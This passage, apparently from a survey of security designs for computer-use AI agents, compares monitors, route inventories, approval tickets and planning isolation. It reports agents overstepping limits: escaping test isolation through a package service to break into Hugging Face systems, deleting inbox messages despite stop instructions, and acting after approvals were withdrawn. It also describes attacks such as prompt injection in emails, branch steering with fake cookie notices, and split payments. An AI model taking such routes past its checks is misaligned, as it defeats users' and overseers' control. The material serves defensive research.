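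Zou and colleagues argue for their design but don't test it. It depends on the agent having no other access to its tools, and eBPF is mainly a Linux facility. The design also suits a brief, single-purpose command better than a browser. A browser stays open for hundreds of clicks, so the kernel's list would have to include every site and file the whole task might need. Among the system calls that list allows, one that carries an order to Amazon looks much like one that carries a search.

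### Coverage against meaning

A monitor placed lower in the system is harder to avoid but usually has less information about what an action means. Virtual machine introspection had the same trade-off, since a hypervisor could read all of a guest's memory but interpreting it was difficult. The table shows this trade-off for an order for a $49 coffee maker, assuming that each monitor works as designed.

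| What the monitor checks | What it knows about the order | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites the agent may use (Chrome) | The agent is acting on Amazon | Any action on a permitted site |
| Web requests, with a site map (CELLMATE) | This is an order, and the page shows $49 | WebSocket messages, unlisted requests and anything outside the browser |
| A machine's files and network traffic (Kairos) | A POST request is going to an address at Amazon, after certain pages came in | Any route the operator overlooked |
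| A tool's system calls (AgentKernel's third step) | The browser is sending encrypted data to Amazon | Any misuse of a permitted file or destination |

Kairos decrypts network traffic, so it has access to the same order request as CELLMATE, but it lacks the map that identifies the request as an order. A developer could add one. The combined monitor would then recognise the order whether the agent clicked a button or wrote a script to send the request. It would still have trouble with the total if the page calculates that figure itself, because Kairos reads what the server sent, not what the browser displays. It would also have to hold the key to all of the machine's encrypted traffic, which would make it a more valuable target for attackers.

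Schneider noted that his example rule, which forbids sending messages after reading a file, works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An operator has a better chance of covering them all at a lower layer, because a machine has far fewer network connections to the outside than its applications have buttons and commands.

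Even then, an operator can overlook a route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in isolated tests, had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through a shared service. The agents used that service to send their own requests and went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restriction on direct connections worked, but nothing checked what the package service sent on the agents' behalf.

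The position paper also explains why choosing a layer is harder for agents than for ordinary software. In a conventional computer, each layer makes the decisions it has the right information to make. The operating system decides which files a browser may write, but it doesn't have to understand cookies (small files that often keep a user logged in), because the browser decides which ones to send to which site. An agent turns a request such as "tidy up my inbox" directly into clicks and commands, with no layer in between that works with the same concepts as the request.

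This is slightly overstated for browser agents, whose clicks still pass through the browser's layers on the way to the server. The browser lacks a layer that represents actions as orders, messages and deletions, and CELLMATE's site map adds one for each website whose developers write the map. Desktop programs often have no equivalent. A click in an accounting program may end as a write to a single database file, where correcting an invoice and deleting it can look alike.

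## Covering every route to the same effect and checking again when it takes hold

Suppose a user allows an agent to give one contractor read access to one code repository. A monitor watches the sharing dialog on the hosting site, reads every field correctly and stops the agent from inviting anyone else. But the agent also has a command-line tool that can change the same access list. If nothing checks the tool's commands, the agent can invite a stranger without opening the dialog. Zhu and Wang use a similar case to explain why even a perfect check on clicks gives incomplete protection.

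Zheng and Yang (2026) designed *CONTINUITY* to link the separate security checks on an agent's actions. They prove that the security guarantee fails if any path to a protected kind of effect avoids the check, because an attacker who controls the agent can take that path, however well the check works on the others. They treat actions with the same effects as equivalent, so a rule against leaking data has to cover email, web requests, the browser, the shell and messages to other agents.

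Telling the agent in its prompt to use only the dialog doesn't solve the problem. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. The model may not apply the rule, text on a web page may persuade it to do something else, and nobody can analyse a large model completely enough to exclude these failures. Checks written in code can also be too narrow. Li and colleagues tested three deployed coding agents and found that access checks applied to individual tools, not the whole process, so an agent could sometimes use one tool to complete an action that another had refused.

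### Listing the routes and testing the cut

In Zhu and Wang's method, the developer first finds the commit point, where the change becomes lasting (here, the site's access list), then works backwards to every place from which the agent could cause that change. Each route's record lists its interface, its entry, the check it passes through and its commit point, and these records form an inventory with a version number.

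The routes also form a graph. A cut is a set of points that every path from an entry to the commit point has to cross. If C is the set of checks, the routes are covered when

every path from an entry to its commit point contains at least one point in C.

In the graph below, the sharing dialog and the web API (the interface that other programs use) both lead to the check. The command-line tool has no edge to the check because it writes to the access list directly.

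```
sharing dialog ───► check ───► access list
                      ▲             ▲
web API ──────────────┘             │
                                    │
command line ───────────────────────┘
```

To test the cut, a program deletes the check from the graph and searches for any remaining path to the access list. The dialog and the web API no longer have a path, but the command line does, so the test fails and identifies the bypass. To fix it, the developer has to connect the command line to the check and also remove its direct connection to the access list, which would otherwise still bypass the check.

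The test is quick and doesn't require interpreting what the agent is doing, but it checks only the routes included in the graph. If the developer forgot to include the command line, the graph would contain two well-guarded routes and pass.

### From a request to a receipt

When the agent asks to share the repository, the protocol proceeds as follows.

1. **Find the route.** The monitor looks up the request's route in the current inventory and refuses the request if there is no record.
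2. **Translate the request.** Each route has a translator that produces the same standard description of the effect. Its ten fields include who is acting, the operation, the resource, the recipient and the commit point. The translator has to write out any defaults. If the command grants write access unless told otherwise, the description must include "write".
3. **Decide.** The policy compares this description with what the user granted. It ignores the interface, so the dialog and the command line get the same answer for the same effect. It also considers earlier actions. For example, reading a confidential document in one program and sending its contents to an outsider from another counts as a disclosure, even if the user allowed each step separately.
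4. **Issue a ticket.** The ticket names the agent, the request, the route, the effect and the user's grant. It also records the current version of the access list and the history of effects so far.
5. **Check again at the commit point.** The monitor translates the request a second time and compares every item on the ticket with the current state. The comparison and the change happen as one operation.
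6. **Return a receipt.** The service confirms which ticket it used and what the access list looked like before and after.

A ticket works on only one route. If the agent gets a ticket for the dialog and presents it on the command line, the monitor cancels it and requires a new one, even if the effect looks the same. Zhu and Wang chose this rule because the command line might interpret a name differently or fill in different defaults.

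If a connection drops and the service may have made the change but no valid receipt arrives, the monitor reports the result as unknown rather than refused, because the agent might respond to a refusal by trying again and repeating the action. Every ticket for the same request carries the same key, which the service accepts only once, so an agent can't turn one request into two orders by switching from the browser to the API.

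This doesn't enforce a total spending limit, because if the agent orders a second coffee maker under a new request number, that order gets a new key. Zhu and Wang's example policy tracks disclosures across several actions, but a developer would have to write a rule that adds up spending.

Recording the whole history would also force an agent that prepares several actions at once to request new tickets repeatedly. Any effect that takes hold after the monitor issues a ticket changes the history, so the ticket no longer matches.

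### Results on a declared set of routes

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document, sending a message and granting access. Each family was available through five interfaces, making 60 routes in all: graphical, command line, API, script and Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools). They generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two versions of the software that passes requests to the monitor, producing 3,464 traces, or records of simulated runs.

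| Scenario | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted effect, through each interface | 960 | Went through |
| A forbidden effect, through each interface | 960 | Refused |
| A forbidden effect, retried through another interface | 768 | Refused |
| A ticket presented on the wrong route | 192 | Refused, then went through with a new ticket |
| A change in the target after the ticket was issued | 192 | Refused |
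| A request naming an interface outside the inventory | 192 | Refused |
| A confidential read followed by an outside message | 200 | Message refused |

All these results matched the specification. Zhu and Wang also damaged the inventory or graph in 24 ways, and the test rejected all 24. Five of them added a real path around the check.

They then scored simpler designs on the same scenarios. A guard on only the graphical interface gave the right answer in 576 of the 1,732. Applying one policy to every interface raised this to 1,440. The remaining 292 errors involved switched routes, changed targets and harmful combinations of actions. These results support each part of the design, but the scores depend on how many scenarios of each kind Zhu and Wang chose to generate, so they don't estimate how often a real agent would get past a simpler monitor.

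The tests show that the protocol behaves as specified on a declared set of routes. They involved no real agent or desktop application, and the requests arrived already divided into labelled fields. The 192 requests from outside the inventory are also an easier case than the forgotten command line, because they reached the monitor, which could refuse them, whereas a real bypass never reaches it. Zhu and Wang have kept their code and traces private, so other researchers can't yet repeat the tests.

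### Nine premises and a real desktop

Zhu and Wang prove that, under nine premises, every protected effect matches a registered route and a permission that was valid when the effect took hold. For each premise, they also give a short example of what goes wrong without it. The table compares the premises with an ordinary desktop where an agent can use a browser and several applications.

| Premise | How realistic it is on a desktop |
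|---|---|
| The inventory and graph match the real system exactly | Very hard to establish, because applications and their features keep changing |
| The cut test works correctly | Realistic, since searching a graph is a standard computation |
| Each translator describes the true effect | Realistic for a few fixed commands, but not for every click or shell command |
| Identities, permissions, the state of the target and the time come from reliable sources | Realistic for the user's grants and the clock, but only the service can report its own state |
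| Labels such as "confidential" survive a change of interface | Often false, because text loses its label when the agent copies it or reads it from a screenshot |
| The policy ignores the interface | Realistic, because the developer writes the policy |
| The final check and the change are a single operation | Possible only if the application or service supports it, and few do so for agents |
| Receipts match the real change and survive a lost reply | Possible only if the service supports it, since a "Thank you" page proves little |
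| Attackers can't forge records or signatures | Realistic with standard cryptography |

The premise about translators assumes away most of the difficulty of interpreting clicks. In Zhu and Wang's design, the graphical route begins with a completed form from a handler that the developer has registered, not with a click at a pair of coordinates. An application could supply this form if its developer cooperates, but a monitor outside an unfamiliar application would still have to work out what the click does.

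The hardest premise to satisfy is that the inventory includes every route. An agent might share a repository through any browser on the machine, a desktop client, the command line, a direct web request or a script that contains an access token. It can also create new routes as it works, for example by installing a program or setting up a job that runs on the hosting site's own servers. Because of Rice's theorem, the developer can't guarantee a complete inventory by inspecting every program in advance.

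Even a careful review may miss a route. If a developer had an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each of 60 routes, the chance of finding them all would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. Zheng and Yang proved that one missed route defeats the guarantee for that kind of effect.

Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover a route missing from the inventory. They recommend that a developer who finds one publish a new version of the inventory, which cancels the tickets issued under the old version. This can't reverse anything the agent has already done through the missing route. They also advise offering the shell as a set of limited commands or leaving it out of the inventory. Leaving it out makes the theorem accurate but doesn't stop the agent from using the shell, so the developer also has to remove or confine the shell.

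### One gate as the only network exit

A developer can rely less on a perfect inventory of routes by making forgotten routes fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) does this for network connections.

Khan first tested six frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. In five of them, a pause for human approval stopped only one branch of the agent's work. Another action in the same step could still go ahead while the person was deciding, so a rejection might come too late. When real models ran on unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

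To fix this, Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must call for permission before it acts. SoundGate holds actions that need approval and refuses repeats and any action that a person has rejected or cancelled. The developer has to add this call to every tool, and if they forget one, that tool acts without a check.

Khan therefore uses the operating system to prevent the tools from connecting to anything except the gate. One version runs them in a separate network environment with no outside connection. Another makes the Linux kernel refuse connections to any address except the gate's. If the developer forgot to change a tool, it produces an error the first time it tries to reach the internet instead of bypassing the gate, and someone will notice the mistake.

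Khan notes that under these network restrictions, a tool can still write to a file that another program will act on, send a message to a program on the same machine, or share memory with it. In a test, an unmodified tool did all three, but it could do none of them after Khan added a filter on its system calls.

Local channels matter especially for a computer-use agent because they can carry its clicks. On Linux, a program normally reaches the window system through a local connection. An agent with no internet access of its own could therefore click in a browser that is online, and the browser would send the request. Blocking the local connection would close this route, but it would also stop the agent from using the screen.

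The developer would have to put the agent and every application it can click inside the same confined environment, such as a virtual machine. The gate would then receive the browser's traffic, but it would still need something like CELLMATE's site maps to identify which requests place orders or share files.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. The agents hold no login that can change anything, and the cloud service accepts changes only from a broker and the temporary identities the broker creates.

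The agent submits its proposed change to a separate approval system, which signs a certificate for that change. The broker then checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has used the certificate before, that the approval is still valid, and that the target hasn't changed too much since the approval. If every check passes, the broker obtains a temporary credential limited to that action and makes the change.

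In the repository example, the service would give only the broker permission to change the access list. It would then refuse the change whether the agent used the sharing dialog, the command or a route nobody had considered. The developer would have to list every identity with permission to make the change, rather than every way the agent could request it. The service already records most of these identities, but the developer would also have to find credentials stored in scripts or configuration files.

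He and Yu tested a prototype with Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. They ran 1,000 cases each of nine kinds of invalid request or system fault, including altered requests and reused certificates, and the prototype blocked them all. It added about 28 milliseconds to a typical change in Kubernetes and 137 milliseconds to one in Amazon's service.

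In these tests, the broker or one of its components rejected the request. None of the nine scenarios tested whether the cloud service would reject an agent that had kept its own login. He and Yu assume that it would, and their theorem depends on this. This is reasonable if administrators configure the service correctly, but He and Yu acknowledge that removing standing permissions from an existing system is complicated.

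This is harder to apply to an agent that uses the user's own browser. A browser logged in to a shop, an email account and a code repository already holds credentials for all three. The user could instead sign the agent in to separate accounts with fewer permissions. This would work for a repository that has separate permissions for reading files and managing access. Many personal accounts don't separate permissions this way, so anyone who can fill a shopping cart can also place the order.

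### Approvals that end before the effect

Even if every route leads to a check, the user may withdraw an approval after the agent has read it. The withdrawal doesn't change the repository, so comparing the repository's version number before and after wouldn't reveal it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that the service should check the approval in the same operation that makes the change.

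Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories about related failures in three agent products. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did, such as when a product displayed one command and ran another. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, a person approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the agent ran the new version under the old approval.

Checking each fact separately can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a user approves a change to version 7 of a record, and the record then advances to version 8. The user approves a change to version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A monitor that checks separately for an active approval and an approval for version 8 will find both, even though the approval for version 8 is no longer active. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires all the evidence to come from one complete justification. The agent may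 proceed if another complete justification still covers the action.

Telling the agent about a change helps but doesn't replace this check. In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro changed an approval or another required fact during 36 trials per model. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 unauthorised changes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With a notice, GPT completed one and Sonnet none, but two smaller open models still completed 10 and 15. A notice can't help if the approval ends after the agent last looks.

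If one service controls both the approval and the change, it can check the approval and make the change in one step. If different services control them, the approval service can issue a reservation that works once and expires quickly. The service making the change uses up the reservation as it does so. But withdrawing the original approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the change can happen at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issues it.

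A shorter reservation reduces this delay but causes more legitimate actions to fail. In a test where 16 workers simultaneously changed separate records on one cloud machine, about 96 per cent of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and nearly all finished when the limit was 300 milliseconds.

CONTINUITY also checks for expiry and withdrawal immediately before the effect, and it adds a check on any changes made to the request before then. In Zheng and Yang's example, a policy check approves a payment to a merchant's nickname. A faulty component replaces the nickname with an attacker's account number, and the system then issues a permit for the altered payment. The final check finds that the permit and the payment match exactly, but both contain the wrong account. CONTINUITY requires a trusted directory to confirm that the account belongs to that nickname.

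Zheng and Yang simulated 2,560 attacks on CONTINUITY, and none caused a harmful effect. A simpler design, which checked the policy first and the exact action at the end but not the changes between them, let 65.6 per cent of the attacks through. Zheng and Yang built the attacks from 32 kinds of fault they had defined themselves, so the result shows that their program enforces its rules but doesn't measure how often it would stop a real attacker. When they removed the requirement that every route use the final check, harmful effects got through, even though the checks on the normal route still worked.

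## Deciding in advance what the agent may do

Even if a monitor covers every route and reads each effect correctly at the commit point, it needs a rule for which effects to allow. When the agent is about to send an email, for example, the monitor must compare the recipient, text and attachment with that rule before releasing the email. The user's request supplies only part of the rule.

The request "reply to the latest invoice email and attach the receipt" permits one reply with one attachment, and gives the agent no reason to delete mail or pay anyone. It doesn't specify which senders are genuine suppliers, which of several files is the receipt, what the reply may reveal, or whether everyone copied on the invoice should get the reply too. A human assistant who knew the business would fill in these details from experience, but an agent relies largely on the mailbox, which anyone can send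 messages to.

A request also describes a goal, which is different from a permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that permissions sometimes have to work against the goal. For example, sending the supplier the whole receipts folder would deliver the right receipt, but few users would allow it.

Users rarely supply the rest of the rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people from outside the software industry set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for an agent's spending, messages, deletions and access to private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act.

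The agent could work out the missing details, but once it has read a stranger's email, the stranger may have influenced the answer. Three recent designs therefore fix permissions or plans earlier. CSAgent does this when a developer prepares an application, CaMeL-NOVA after the user's request but before the first screenshot, and Secure-CUA before each action. (CELLMATE also chooses its policies from the request alone.)

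### Rules that come with the application

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents CSAgent, which controls access for agents that use graphical interfaces, command lines or programming interfaces. A developer writes the rules for an application, or has a language model draft them, before any user makes a request. The rules are written in advance because policies that a model writes while the agent is running vary. When Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times, the versions had an average similarity of only 0.76.

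CSAgent treats each thing an application can do as a function, and gives a risky function a separate policy for each purpose a user might have. To compose and send an email, for example, the user must have named the recipients explicitly. For an automatic reply, the original message must deserve one, so it can't come from someone on the spam list, and the reply mustn't contain sensitive content. If P(f, i) is the policy for function f and intent i, the agent may perform f only if

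every rule in P(f, i) is true.

CSAgent needs a map from buttons to functions because a click doesn't specify which function it will run. During development, a language model reads the application's source code and finds each button's class, its resource ID (a name that Android developers give to a control), and the code that runs when someone presses it. An analysis tool then traces what that code calls. CSAgent uses the map while the agent is running.

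1. The user makes a request. A language model selects the matching intents from the application's list and extracts details such as a recipient's name. The agent begins its own reasoning at the same time, so this adds little delay.
2. The agent chooses a point to click. CSAgent captures the tree of controls, finds the one at those coordinates and reads its application, class and resource ID.
3. These identify the function, and the function and intent together identify the policy.
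4. An operating system service compares the rules with current facts from the request, the system and the agent's earlier actions.
5. If a rule fails, the service asks the user or gives the agent a hint so that it can try something else.

Source code is better evidence of what a button does than its label, but a monitor rarely has the source code of a commercial application, and that code doesn't show what happens on a server. A resource ID may also identify the kind of button but not its target. For example, the "Delete" buttons on every row of an Android list usually share one ID. CSAgent relies on the agent's software to request each check, so that software is part of the trusted computing base.

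Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent defends against 99.56 per cent of attacks. This figure comes from averaging three quite different tests.

| Test | Interface | Test cases | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Programming interface | Prompt injections against a running agent | 0% |
| AgentBench | Command line | User requests paired with actions that don't fit them | 0.11% |
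| AndroidWorld | Graphical | User requests paired with actions that don't fit them | 1.21% |

The average is 0.44 per cent, which leaves 99.56 per cent. The graphical test is the most relevant to computer-use agents. It measured how often the policies rejected an action that plainly didn't match the request, but it did not include an attacker looking for gaps in the rules.

The 1.99 per cent overhead is the average increase in running time. Agents also complete fewer tasks with CSAgent, though Gong and colleagues report this loss as 5.42 per cent in one place and 15.58 per cent in another. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 54.26 to 41.61 per cent. Revising the policies raised it to 54.23 per cent, but the revisions used logs from the same tests, so policies for unfamiliar tasks would probably do worse.

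Gong and colleagues also prove that CSAgent never lets an unsafe function run. However, they define a risky function as safe if it satisfies its policy, so the proof doesn't show that the policy is right.

In the invoice task, the user hasn't named a recipient, so the published rules for composing an email would block the reply and CSAgent would have to ask the user. A developer could add a "reply" intent that allows the original sender as recipient, but that rule would accept whoever sent the message.

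### A plan written before the first screenshot

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents CaMeL-NOVA, a design that divides the agent into two models. The planner reads the user's request but never sees the screen, while the perception model sees the screen but can't change the plan. The design adapts CaMeL, an earlier system for protecting agents that call named tools such as "send email".

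The planner writes a complete program before the agent does anything. Because it can't look at the screen, it has to provide a branch for every situation it can foresee. Part of the program for the invoice task might work like this:

1. The perception model describes the screen.
2. A separate check compares the description with "the inbox is open". If they match, the program continues. Otherwise, it takes a branch that opens the mail program.
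3. The perception model returns the coordinates of "the newest email that contains an invoice", and the program clicks there.

Later steps open a reply, enter the text, attach a file and send the message. The planner can write "Please find the receipt attached" in advance, so the invoice can't influence the wording.

This gives the agent control flow integrity, so it can perform only the actions in the plan, in an order the plan allows. If an email tells the agent to forward the whole mailbox, the agent won't do it, because the plan contains no such step. A user or another monitor can also inspect the plan before it runs, but the plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

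Isolation reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. An unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 15 steps each. With CaMeL-NOVA, it completed 31 of them (28.4 per cent) on the first attempt and 62 (56.9 per cent) in at least one of five attempts. The higher rate is relevant in practice only if someone can pick out the successful attempt and the failures do no damage. A test can reset the computer after each attempt, but some failures in real use, such as sending a wrong reply to a supplier, can't be undone.

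Some tasks don't suit this design. If the invoice requires the receipt to go through a supplier's website, the necessary steps are in the email, which the planner isn't allowed to read.

### Branch steering

The perception model still reads content that attackers control, and its answers determine which branch runs and where each click lands. Foerster and colleagues call an attack on these answers branch steering, and they demonstrated it with cookie notices. Planners routinely include a step to find and dismiss such a notice, so an attacker can place an advertisement that looks like one. The perception model returns the coordinates of the fake button, and the program, still following the agent's plan, clicks it and opens the attacker's site in the browser.

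Foerster and colleagues tried two defences that use other models to check the perception model's answers. The first, which checked answers against the page's structure, flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used a standard Google advertisement and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. The second, which also used the screenshot, flagged 5 of 10 attacks that used a more flexible type of advertisement and raised false alarms on 3 of 17 harmless tasks. Neither check caught a further attack, in which small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the perception model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it.

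The possible harm depends on what the plan contains. An attacker can send the agent to a malicious site with one wrong answer from the perception model. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that both reads and sends data, and usually has to mislead the model at both steps. Foerster and colleagues consider such plans uncommon, but the invoice task requires one because the agent has to read an email, choose a file and send it.

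Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, found that an attacker doesn't have to change the branch. They asked CaMeL-NOVA to upvote a forum post on a page where they had placed a fake moderator's notice giving false coordinates for the button. In four of five runs, the agent downvoted a different post. The program was correct, but the click landed on the wrong control, as in the visual confused deputy.

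### Committing to one action at a time

Secure-CUA, the system that Choudhary and colleagues propose, hides untrusted content from the models that choose actions and locate buttons. It also plans only one action at a time.

1. A browser extension covers untrusted regions, such as messages, reviews and advertisements, with numbered placeholders.
2. A model that sees only this masked screen writes a short program for the next action. The program fixes which questions to ask about the covered regions, what type of answer each question allows, and how to use the answers.
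3. An isolated model looks at the relevant region and answers. A number, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list can select a branch in the program. Free text remains sealed. The program can enter it in a text box, return it to the user or compare it with a fixed phrase, but the model that writes the programs never reads it.
4. Another model finds the target on the masked screen. The software then inserts any sealed text and carries out the action.

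Let T be the trusted part of the screen and U the untrusted part. If q selects the information to retrieve and g turns it into an action, then the action is

a = g(T, q(U)).

Secure-CUA fixes the questions, q, and the permitted uses of their answers, g, before any model reads U. An attacker can change the answers but not q or g.

For the invoice task, suppose regions 3, 4 and 5 cover the newest three emails. A program to open the right one might be:

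```
for row in [3, 4, 5]:
    if query(row, "Does this email contain an invoice?", bool):
        emit(Click("email row", anchor=row))
```

The wording of an email can produce a "yes", but it can't add a click on "Delete".

Choudhary and colleagues ran Secure-CUA on 400 tasks across four websites, using three models and repeating each task five times. It completed 53.55 per cent of them, compared with 55.12 per cent for an unprotected agent and 13.17 per cent for CaMeL-NOVA, the design by Foerster and colleagues. Writing a new program for each screen probably accounts for much of the advantage over CaMeL-NOVA, because the model doesn't have to foresee the whole task. But Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent, and nobody can review a complete plan in advance.

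None of these runs included an attack. The security claim rests on a proof that assumes the extension covers everything an attacker controls and the system finds the right button on the masked screen. The researchers wrote 231 labelling rules by hand for the four websites. If a rule is missing, or a redesign breaks one, the attacker's text reaches the models that the masking was supposed to protect.

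### When a permitted action does harm

| Design | Fixed before the agent reads the invoice | Left open | Permitted action that can still do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAgent | Conditions for sending an email | Anything the rules don't mention, such as the choice of file | Sending the wrong file to an approved recipient |
| CaMeL-NOVA | The steps and their fallbacks | Which email and file match the planner's descriptions | Replying to an email that only looks like the right one |
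| Secure-CUA | The questions for the next action and the uses of their answers | Whether the answers are true | Attaching a file because of a false answer |

Suppose a supplier's invoice arrived yesterday, and today a stranger sends an email titled "Invoice 1043". The stranger's email contains no hidden instructions, and it is the latest invoice email. CaMeL-NOVA and Secure-CUA could both reply to the stranger with a receipt that shows the user's address and purchases. Neither would break its guarantee, because the request didn't exclude unknown senders.

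Secure-CUA's masking can make this mistake harder to notice. Rules that treat email as untrusted should also cover the sender's name and address, so the model that decides to click "Send" wouldn't see who will get the reply. Its program could compare the address with the supplier's real one, but only if the user or a trusted address book provides it.

An agent can also send the wrong contents to the right recipient. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. When the agent asks to send this file, the recipient, the tool and the file name all look acceptable, because the problem lies in how the agent made the file.

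The monitor therefore records the sources of each file. If an agent builds a file from several sources, the file inherits the restrictions on all of them, even if the agent copied only part of each. In tests with two small models, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess reduced harmful effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. With incomplete records, however, the monitor detected only 63.8 per cent of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86.2 per cent. An agent that copies text between windows with the mouse could easily leave gaps in these records.

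The agent is unlikely to catch these problems for the monitor. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a fact about a person made a permitted confirmation harmful. When asked whether they should stop, the agents said yes in 29 to 45 per cent of the harmful tasks if the fact was in the record in front of them, but in only 2 to 14 per cent if they had read it several screens earlier. Asking this question reduced harmful confirmations by 5.3 percentage points for agents without extended reasoning and 11.5 points for agents with it, but many still went ahead.

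### Asking the user

When the rules don't settle a case, the usual fallback is to ask the user. The monitor has to enforce the pause itself, because the agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her instructions to stop. The pause also has to come before the action takes effect. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most agents ran from start to finish and left users to inspect the result, which is too late if the agent has already sent an email.

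Hossain and colleagues measured how well people judge these prompts. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups that saw different amounts of information. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
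| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly need to know more than the next action. It is less certain that explaining the consequence works better than listing the same facts in order, since the results are also compatible with no difference. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. They may do worse in everyday use, where harmful requests are rare and people get used to clicking "Allow".

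In Yan's larger study, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these excesses, while those who set standing rules in advance blocked 39.6 per cent. In the second group, 148 excesses went ahead, 133 of them because the person approved them when asked. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But they also approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages that the task didn't require.

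People may also approach these prompts in the wrong frame of mind. *Are You Sure?* (2026) argues that someone who delegates a task to an agent tends to ask "Is this done?" instead of "Is this safe?" Frequent prompts make the problem worse. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from agent users and found that automatic approval was a factor in 80. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files were a factor in 31, and some reports involved both.

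Even careful users can judge only the actions the monitor sends them for approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker could always get a payment through by splitting it into amounts too small to require approval. A limit on the total stopped this every time.

For the invoice reply, a useful prompt would show the original request, the recipient's full address, the text of the reply, and the receipt itself, along with the file's source. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show much less, typically a raw command on a single line.

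Careless approvals can also weaken the rules for other people. When a user overrides one of CSAgent's refusals, the system logs this as a sign that the policy may be too strict, and a language model can then suggest a looser rule to the developer. All users of an application share one policy, so a developer who accepts these suggestions unchecked could remove a restriction for everyone because a few people clicked "Allow" without reading.
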